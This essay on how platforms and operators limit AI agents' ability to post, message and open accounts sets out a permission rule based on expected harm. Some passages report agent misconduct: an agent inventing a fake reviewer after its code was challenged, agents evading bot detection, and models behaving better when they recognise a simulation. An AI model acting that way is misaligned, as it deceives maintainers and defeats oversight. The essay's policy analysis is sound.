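The social network X regulates automated posts more strictly when they address particular people. Under its *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, an account can publish automated posts for information or entertainment without special approval. It can send automated replies or mentions only to people who have asked for contact on X or clearly shown that they want it, for example by replying to one of the account's posts. It may send one reply per interaction and must offer an easy way to opt out. X prohibits searching for a keyword and automatically replying to everyone who used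 it.

X also requires consent for automated direct messages. Following an account or allowing messages from anyone doesn't count as consent, and an existing conversation doesn't necessarily show that someone wants automated messages. This rule is stricter than the thread check described earlier, which would let an agent reply to anyone who had written in the same thread.

The operator of a bot that uses AI to write its replies on X needs X's written approval in advance, as well as the recipient's permission. The AI Village agents would have needed both if they had sent their thank-you notes as replies on X.

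X requires an app to explain what it will do and get the user's express consent before it takes automated actions through their account. Connecting the app to the account doesn't count as consent, and the app must ask again if its purpose changes substantially.

X also prohibits running several accounts for substantially similar purposes. It bans automation that operates its website instead of using its API, the interface it provides for programs. X can cut off a developer who misuses the API, but to stop an agent that uses the website through a browser, it first has to detect that the visitor isn't a person.

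### Who may propose code on GitHub

GitHub is more open by default. Anyone with an account can usually propose a change to a public project, called a pull request, unless its maintainers restrict contributions. In February 2026 GitHub added settings that let maintainers turn pull requests off or accept them only from collaborators, people they have already given special access. An older control lets them limit comments and pull requests to established accounts, previous contributors or collaborators for up to six months.

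These settings restrict people as well as agents. Limiting proposals to previous contributors would have kept MJ Rathbun's out of matplotlib, but it would also have excluded the newcomers for whom the volunteers had labelled that task.

Some projects have closed or narrowed contributions anyway. curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, used to pay people who found security flaws in it. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reported that the share of submissions identifying a real vulnerability, once more than 15 per cent, fell below 5 per cent in 2025. If three volunteers each spend half an hour on every report, finding one real vulnerability takes 10 hours of their combined time at 15 per cent and 30 hours at 5 per cent.

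curl ended the payments at the end of January 2026. By then the programme had paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, so honest researchers lost something too. But a ban on agents would not have solved the problem, because a person can paste a chatbot's false report into a form just as easily. Ending the rewards removed a reason to submit such reports, whoever sent them.

Other projects restrict who can contribute. In January 2026 tldraw, which makes drawing software, began automatically closing pull requests from outsiders. Ghostty, a terminal program, began requiring someone trusted to vouch for newcomers. In BIPs' *Add AI policy*, a September 2026 discussion of rules for proposed changes to Bitcoin, one participant wanted all contributions held to the same high standard, but did not want autonomous agents to open or drive changes for now.

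The three platforms differ in what they leave open and in who grants exceptions:

| Platform | What it leaves open | What needs permission | Who gives permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Reading | Bot editing, task by task | Volunteer reviewers |
| X | Automated posts that address nobody | Automated replies and direct messages | The recipient, and also X for AI-written replies |
| GitHub | Proposals to most public projects | Proposals to projects that have restricted them | Each project's maintainers |

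### Permission by type of action

A website can also set separate permissions for reading, writing and registering. HUMAN Security, a company that sells protection against bots, offers such a system. According to HUMAN Security's *Manage AI agent permissions*, a site's administrator can allow or deny six kinds of activity for each agent:

- reading content and product pages
- engaging with users and content, including messages and comments
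- creating accounts
- logging in for a user
- changing a user's account details
- making purchases

The administrator can also cap an agent's requests per minute. The software blocks an agent with read-only permission from even opening login or checkout pages. A discussion forum could therefore let an agent search old threads but not register or reply.

The categories are still fairly broad. "Engage" covers both playing a video and messaging a stranger, so a site that permits one also permits the other unless it adds its own rules.

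The system isn't fully default-deny either. If an administrator makes no choice, HUMAN Security assigns permissions based on how well it can verify the agent and what the agent usually does. An agent that often posts comments might therefore receive permission to post them. A site that wants to be stricter has to deny those permissions itself, and administrators can set permissions only for agents that HUMAN Security already recognises.

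### Moltbook's open door

Moltbook, a social network that opened in late January 2026, was built for agents to post and vote on one another's posts. A user registers an agent by downloading a few files, and Moltbook issues a key that lets the agent post. *Agents run amok* (Kirk, 2026), an article for the identity-management company Okta, reported that more than 1.6 million agents had registered within days, although some were simple spam bots.

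The number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of people behind them. The security company Wiz examined Moltbook's database and found about 17,000 owners behind roughly 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each. On a site that counts votes by account, one person with 88 agents can outvote 87 people with one each.

The network also had less conversation than its size suggested. The researcher David Holtz analysed its first three and a half days and found that 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply and about a third of messages were exact copies of widely repeated templates. Kirk describes the network as full of spam and malicious content.

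Moltbook had also left its database exposed, including owners' email addresses, private messages and the keys that agents used to post. Anyone who found the keys could have posted as another person's agent, perhaps to promote a fraudulent cryptocurrency. Moltbook fixed the fault after at least two parties reported it. The exposure was an ordinary security mistake and could have happened on a site with stricter registration. The large number of agents per owner is better evidence of what happens when registration takes almost no effort.

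Few people would be upset to find agents on a network built for them, such as Moltbook. But those agents can also read and write elsewhere, and their posts may contain prompt injections. For example, an agent called TomWikiAssist posted on Moltbook about its dispute with Wikipedia's editors and got sympathetic advice from another agent.

### Self-declaration and detection

A platform that treats agents differently has to recognise them. The simplest way is for the agent to identify itself. Web browsers and other programs normally send each request with a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software. An agent can include its own name there, and the site can then decide what to allow.

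But the declaration is voluntary and easy to fake. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its users. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

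An operator has little reason to label an agent if the label only gets it blocked. A platform can encourage labeling by offering declared agents benefits such as a faster data service or a route to approval. Wikipedia's bot process does this in principle, because an approved bot can do work that would get an undeclared one blocked.

Platforms also look for agents that don't declare themselves. Software can check how fast a visitor clicks, what kind of browser it uses and whether its network address belongs to a data centre. Human reviewers can examine the writing, as Wikipedia's volunteers did. An agent can evade many of these checks by clicking more slowly, using an ordinary browser or connecting through a home internet connection.

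Agent detectors also flag some people by mistake. Suppose a site has 99,000 human users and 1,000 agents, and its detector flags 90 per cent of the agents and 2 per cent of the people. It flags 900 agents and 1,980 people, so more than two-thirds of those flagged are human. People who use assistive software or privacy tools may be especially likely to be flagged because their activity looks unusual. A false alarm does less harm if the site holds a post for review than if it closes the account.

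### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for making an agent's declaration hard to forge. It uses cryptographic signatures:

1. The company running the agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps one private and publishes the other on its website.
2. The agent's software signs each request with the private key. The signature covers the name of the site it is contacting and an expiry time, which makes it difficult to reuse elsewhere or later.
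3. The site obtains the public key and checks that the signature matches.

A signed request is harder to fake than a user-agent string, which anyone can copy, because producing a valid signature requires the private key. OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT agent, and Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, can check the signatures. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has a working group on this method.

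Like the agent identifiers described earlier, a signature doesn't show that the user approved a particular post, and an agent can leave it off. The site therefore still needs rules about what each agent may do.

The standard could also give a few companies a lot of influence. Most website owners don't have time to judge thousands of keys, so they would probably rely on lists from companies such as Cloudflare. A large AI company can get onto those lists fairly easily, but someone running an agent at home may struggle to get an equally valid key recognised. Published criteria and a way to appeal would reduce this problem, and sites could still accept keys that aren't on the lists.

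### Proof of a person

Platforms could also verify people instead of agents. In 2024 Steven Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which would let someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, would check each applicant and give them only one credential. The holder would appear under a different pseudonym on each site, and cryptography would prevent sites and the issuer from linking those pseudonyms.

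Personhood credentials would address the invented reviewer in the AISI incident. A project that needs two approvals could require them to come from two credentials, so an agent couldn't gain a second approval by opening another account. But a credential can't show who is using it, because its holder could let an agent use it or sell it to someone who runs one. Personhood credentials are therefore more reliable for limiting how many accounts one person can control than for keeping agents out.

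Even that limit weakens with several issuers, because a person could collect one credential from each. But a single issuer could exclude people from every site that required its credential. A government might refuse one to a dissident, for example, and someone without identity documents might be unable to apply.

People who write under pseudonyms would also have to trust the issuer and the cryptography to keep their identities private. A platform could reduce this burden by requiring proof only for actions with large effects, such as approving a software release.

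Working systems for issuing personhood credentials exist, but they are far from universal. Wikipedia, X and GitHub don't require such a credential to register. World, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, scans people's irises to issue one. Authorities in Spain and Kenya have at times halted its collection of biometric data. European Union countries are due to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. These wallets can prove particular facts about a person, but their main purpose isn't to limit how many accounts someone has.

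### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity concerns whether a platform can block an agent that a user has authorised. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had.

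The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned that order on 4 August. It held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, because only the user's browser communicated directly with Amazon, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*. The assistant sent screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity, whose servers returned instructions on where to go next. The court limited its decision to the facts of this case, so a court might rule differently on an agent that connects to a site from its developer's servers.

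The ruling didn't give agents a general right to use any website. Platforms can still rely on their terms of service and technical barriers. The appeals court rejected a further request from Amazon on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

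On 1 December a federal judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended suit against Perplexity but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The device could matter if the assistant connects to Amazon differently on phones and tablets.

In September, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's shopping assistant, without waiting for the courts to settle the question. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see users' passwords.

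Perplexity argues that Amazon objects to shopping agents because they don't look at advertisements, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the appeals court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the anti-hacking laws.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison has some merit, since a shop may have to deal with an agent's mistaken orders. But a purchase mainly concerns the customer and the seller, and the customer has chosen to use the agent. When an agent comments on GitHub or edits Wikipedia, much of the burden falls on volunteers who did not choose to use it, so those platforms have a stronger reason to overrule the user who sent it.

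## What the restrictions cost

The rules that protect Wikipedia's editors and GitHub's maintainers also stop agents from doing tasks their users reasonably want done. A few become impossible, but most just need a person to do one step.

### Tasks that fail and tasks that wait

An agent that can't create accounts can't sign up for a service on its user's behalf. Nylas, which sells mailboxes for agents, gives three examples: a research agent that needs a developer account with a data source, a testing agent that registers for a web service on every run, and a purchasing agent that needs a buyer profile on a marketplace. According to WorkOS's *Agent Registration with Auth.md* (2026), when a service turns such an agent away, usually either the agent gives up or the user registers, creates an access key and pastes it back to the agent.

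For the data source and the marketplace, the user has to register only once. The restriction is a bigger problem for the testing agent, because a person would have to register before every run. The operator can allow registration on a private copy of its own service, but the agent can't repeatedly test somebody else's sign-up page.

Asking a stranger for information usually takes one human step. If a user wants to know whether an archive holds a particular letter, the agent can find the archivist's address and draft the question, and the user can send it. But a user looking for a scarce medicine might want to ask 200 pharmacies in one afternoon, and reading each draft for 30 seconds would take 100 minutes. Approving one fixed text and a list of addresses would take a few minutes, so the restriction mainly rules out large batches of messages that the agent tailors to each recipient.

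A programmer can check an agent's bug fix and submit it. A user who can't program could submit one too, but couldn't tell whether the code was right or answer the maintainer's questions. That user can still report the bug.

A step that takes a minute can delay a task for hours if it needs the user's permission. If the user checks the agent's requests every 12 hours, a request waits six hours on average. If the agent soon reaches a second step that needs permission, it waits almost 12 hours more. The agent can avoid much of the delay by asking at the start for every permission the task is likely to need.

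Technical controls can reduce an agent's usefulness much less than this. Agents completed almost as many tasks with Progent or CaMeL as without them, but the rules in those tests could allow whatever a task required, so the results don't cover tasks that need a capability the policy withholds.

### Agents' code proposals

The best evidence on what agents contribute to open platforms comes from pull requests on GitHub. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced AIDev, a dataset of 456,535 pull requests that five coding agents had opened by 22 June 2025. The paper compared 7,122 of these, from projects that at least 500 GitHub users had bookmarked, with 6,628 pull requests from people.

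| Who wrote it | Merged | Rejected | Median time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 3.9 hours |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 0.3 hours |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 6.9 hours |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 2.4 hours |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.2 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 17.2 hours |

The remaining proposals were presumably still open. The figures for Cursor and Claude Code are based on fewer than 150 proposals each. Agents did best on documentation, where maintainers merged 88.6 per cent of Codex's proposals and 76.5 per cent of people's. Maintainers took a median of 18 minutes to merge Codex's proposals, but Li and colleagues warn that such speed may mean superficial review.

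The dataset had grown to 932,791 pull requests by August 2025, according to Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) in *AIDev*, and a later version has 2.7 million. Acceptance rates vary with the sample. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), maintainers had merged 61 per cent of 11,048 closed pull requests from agents in popular projects. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), the acceptance rate was 83.8 per cent for Claude Code and 91.0 per cent for people, with similar review times.

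Merged proposals aren't always useful. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 proposals by agents to make software run faster, all of which maintainers had merged. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Rejection is also a poor sign of failure. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that only 35.7 per cent of rejected proposals reflected a clear mistake by the agent.

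These figures are weak evidence of what agents contribute when nobody has asked for their help. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out that AIDev doesn't separate proposals agents made on their own from those a person requested. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that Copilot and Devin have their own bot accounts, but the other three agents submit code under their users' names. Many of those users were probably working on their own projects. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that pull requests written with agents' help took a median of 0.6 hours to merge, compared with 9.7 hours for those written by people, but the typical project in its sample had three contributors and three bookmarks.

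Outsiders are less likely to get their pull requests merged, whether or not they use agents. *Building Digital Societies as Ecosystems* (2026) examined pull requests from people who normally worked in other software communities. Maintainers merged 92.1 per cent of requests from people who already had write access to the project and 68.8 per cent of the rest. Qi and colleagues found that maintainers merged about a third of fixes from agents with little or no record in a project, but 70 per cent from those with the strongest records. An uninvited agent like MJ Rathbun had neither write access nor a record.

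Open access can also harm human newcomers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 294 projects which estimated that AI contributions had cut the merge rate of one-time contributors by about 18 per cent. In the paper's own survey of 239 people with code review experience, respondents did not reject a proposal just because an AI wrote it. They wanted a limited change, a reason that fitted the project, proper testing, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code.

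Requiring a human step is less of a burden than it seems, because many projects would demand one anyway. Researchers cited by Rahman and colleagues found AI policies in 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most popular projects. Of those policies, 78 per cent allowed contributions made with AI, but 74 per cent required human involvement. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that people also review more of agents' work than they used to. The share of agents' merged proposals that no person had reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 to near the human rate of about 14 per cent by early 2026. However, the only reviewer was often the developer who had launched the agent, and the study's results on independent review reverse depending on whether that developer counts.

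AIDev covers only code, so it can't show how much people gain when agents message strangers or open accounts. It also doesn't record whether a person or an agent submitted each pull request, so it can't show how much is lost by requiring a person to do it.

### Accounts opened under a user's authority

Some companies now let an agent open an account without pretending to be a person. In April, Cloudflare (2026) announced that agents could create Cloudflare accounts, buy domain names and put websites online, using a system it designed with the payments company Stripe. The user first logs in to Stripe, which vouches for their identity. Cloudflare then opens an account for the user and returns an access key that the agent can use. If the user already has an account, Cloudflare asks them to give the agent access to it.

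The user has to accept Cloudflare's terms, and Stripe never gives the agent the card number. Stripe's default limit lets the agent spend up to $100 a month with each provider. More than 60 providers are now available, so an agent that used them all could in theory spend over $6,000 a month. Kernel, one of the providers, says the default is usually $50, and warns developers that buying its $200 plan will fail until they raise the limit.

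Other safeguards protect the developer's own systems. Banna writes in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that agents work by default with a development version of a product, so a mistake shouldn't affect the version customers use. But Stripe's software saves access keys in a plain text file on the developer's machine, where an agent may be able to read them. Removing a service doesn't delete its keys from the file.

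*Teaching your API to onboard AI agents* (2026), from the login software company WorkOS, describes a different approach, in which the agent registers itself and a real user then claims the account. Until a user claims the account, the service should restrict what the agent can do, because nobody has yet agreed to answer for it.

These systems largely solve the problem of unaccountable accounts, at least for the provider, which knows who the customer is, but they do much less to protect strangers. A spending limit doesn't control what an agent publishes on a new website, because a defamatory post costs no more to host than a harmless one. Stripe's providers also include email and telephone services for agents, so a user who lets an agent open accounts with them should separately limit whom it may contact.

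### A rule for deciding

An operator should grant a capability when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, counting everyone affected. The expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-1,000 chance of $5,000 in damage counts as $5.

Write B for benefits and C for costs, with the subscript *o* for the operator and *t* for third parties. The rule is to grant the capability if

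B_o + B_t > C_o + C_t.

An operator who looks only at its own accounts asks whether B_o > C_o. It will grant too much whenever

0 < B_o − C_o < C_t − B_t,

which means that the operator gains, but other people lose more than the operator gains.

The operator should also compare granting permission with the best alternative, which is usually to have the agent draft and a person decide. Suppose an agent writes 100 fixes a month for software projects that its operator uses but doesn't run. Each merged fix is worth $50 to the operator and $50 to the project's other users. Computing costs $2 a fix. Maintainers spend half an hour on each proposal, and their time is worth $60 an hour even if they are volunteers. Each proposal the agent submits by itself has a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to a serious incident that costs other people $5,000.

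Alternatively, an employee paid the same hourly rate could spend five minutes on each draft and submit the best 30. Suppose this cuts each proposal's risk by 90%. All these figures are invented for illustration.

| Per month | Agent submits all 100 | Employee submits the best 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes merged | 30 | 20 |
| Benefit to the operator | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| Cost to the operator | $200 | $700 |
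| **Operator's net gain** | **$1,300** | **$300** |
| Benefit to other users | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| Maintainers' time | $3,000 | $900 |
| Expected harm from incidents | $500 | $15 |
| **Net gain for everyone** | **−$700** | **$385** |

If the operator counted only its own costs, it would let the agent submit everything and would make an extra $1,000 a month. Everyone together would be $1,085 worse off than if the employee had chosen the proposals.

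If maintainers needed only ten minutes for each proposal, letting the agent submit everything would produce a total gain of $1,300, compared with $985 with the employee. The two gains would be equal at about 14 and a half minutes. The answer also depends on the probability of a serious incident, which is much harder to estimate. If it were one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the expected harm in the first column would rise from $500 to $5,000. AISI's tests can't be used to estimate this probability, because they involved unusual tasks and models without their normal safeguards. An operator who can't put a plausible upper limit on the harm should keep the default.

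An operator that considers only its own gains and losses can also be too strict. For example, a company might find a serious flaw in a library that millions of people use, but not need the fix itself. Reporting the flaw would benefit the company little but could spare others a great deal of harm, so the rule favours giving the company's agent permission only to report it to the library's security contact.

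### Four settings

The rule gives different answers in different settings. The table shows reasonable starting points, which an operator can change for a particular task.

| Setting | New accounts | Messages to strangers | Public writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Only on simulated sites | Only to simulated people or volunteers | Only on simulated sites |
| Consumer assistant | In the user's name, with confirmation | A few at a time, with confirmation | With confirmation |
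| Company's internal agent | An employee registers them | An employee sends them | An employee publishes them |
| Agent with an open-ended goal | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

A capability evaluation can benefit many people, because developers and governments use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. But testers can often get those results without involving outsiders, and AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access. When a test needs live websites, testers can let the agent complete every step except the last. *ClawBench* (2026) gives agents everyday tasks that involve entering information on real sites, then intercepts the final request before it can do anything irreversible.

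The user of a consumer assistant gets nearly all the benefit of the messages it sends, but the recipients do much of the work. If an assistant asks 30 plumbers for quotes on a boiler repair and each spends ten minutes replying, they spend five hours between them, and 29 get nothing for it. Asking three would take half an hour of plumbers' time and would probably get the user a fair price. The user has no reason to prefer the smaller number, so the company that makes the assistant should limit how many businesses it can ask.

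A company's internal agent mostly affects the company's own staff. The company pays for their time, so it has a reason to fix an agent that sends them too many messages. It can therefore let the agent send internal messages and write internal documents fairly freely. An outside project is more likely to accept contributions from an employee who already works with it than from an unknown agent. In the study of contributors from other communities, maintainers merged 87.3 per cent of pull requests from people who had made at least 11 before in the same project, compared with 68.6 per cent from first-time contributors.

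The case for refusing permission is clearest when an agent is left running with an open-ended goal. Nobody can estimate the benefit of a permission without knowing what it is for, and there is no limit on how often the agent will use it. An agent that takes 50 public actions a day takes 1,500 in a month. If each action has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of causing a serious incident, the chance of at least one incident that month is 1 − 0.999^1500, or about 78 per cent. An agent refused permission can still read, work in private and leave requests for a person to consider.

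### Objections

One objection is that restrictions will push people towards open-source agents such as OpenClaw, whose users set their own rules, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. If many people switched, strangers might be worse off than if the mainstream products had been more permissive.

Whether this happens depends on how many users leave and how much harm they do afterwards. Suppose restrictions cut the harm from each user who stays by 80 per cent, while each user who leaves causes twice as much harm as before. If a share *d* of users leaves, total harm falls as long as

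0.2(1 − d) + 2d < 1,

which holds until about 44 per cent of users have left. The users most likely to leave may also be the ones who would cause the most harm, in which case the limit is lower.

AIDev can't show how many people switch. It identifies agents' pull requests by signs of five particular products, such as a bot's account name, so it would miss an OpenClaw agent posting under an invented name. To measure switching, a study would have to follow the same users before and after a product tightened its rules.

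Developers can reduce users' incentive to leave for another agent by offering a legitimate way to do the same task. Banna reports that Hermes, an open-source agent, can open accounts through Stripe, as commercial agents can. With that option, a user who only wants a website has less reason to look for an agent that will invent an identity.

Another objection is that exceptions favour large firms, because a well-known company can get its agents approved when an unknown developer with an equally good agent can't. Some open-source projects already work this way. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) describes projects, including OpenAI's Codex, that accept code only from people they have invited or vouched for, though outsiders can still report problems. Ladybird, a web browser project, takes no pull requests from anyone but its maintainers, according to *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026).

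This is a fair objection to how platforms grant exceptions, but it applies much less to operators' own rules. Someone running an agent at home doesn't need a company's permission to let it post one comment on one bug report. Platforms can make their exceptions fairer by basing them on what an agent has done, as Wikipedia does when volunteers review a bot's trial edits. Open access can also be unfair, since the same flood of AI contributions appears to have made it harder for human newcomers to get their work accepted.

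The objection about realism is harder to answer. Intercepting an agent's final request, as *ClawBench* does, shows whether the agent would have posted something but not how it would have responded to a reply. In AISI's July incident, the agent invented a reviewer only after a real person challenged its code. A simulator can replace that person, but models sometimes recognise simulations and behave better in them.

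Evaluators could recruit programmers who consent to a test in which they review code on a private copy of GitHub, without telling them which contributors are agents. Such tests would be slower and more expensive than simulations, and a model might still detect that the site was a copy. To measure how much realism is lost, evaluators would need to compare the results with agents' behaviour on the live internet. They could perhaps use records of ordinary use for this, rather than run another test on people who never agreed to it.
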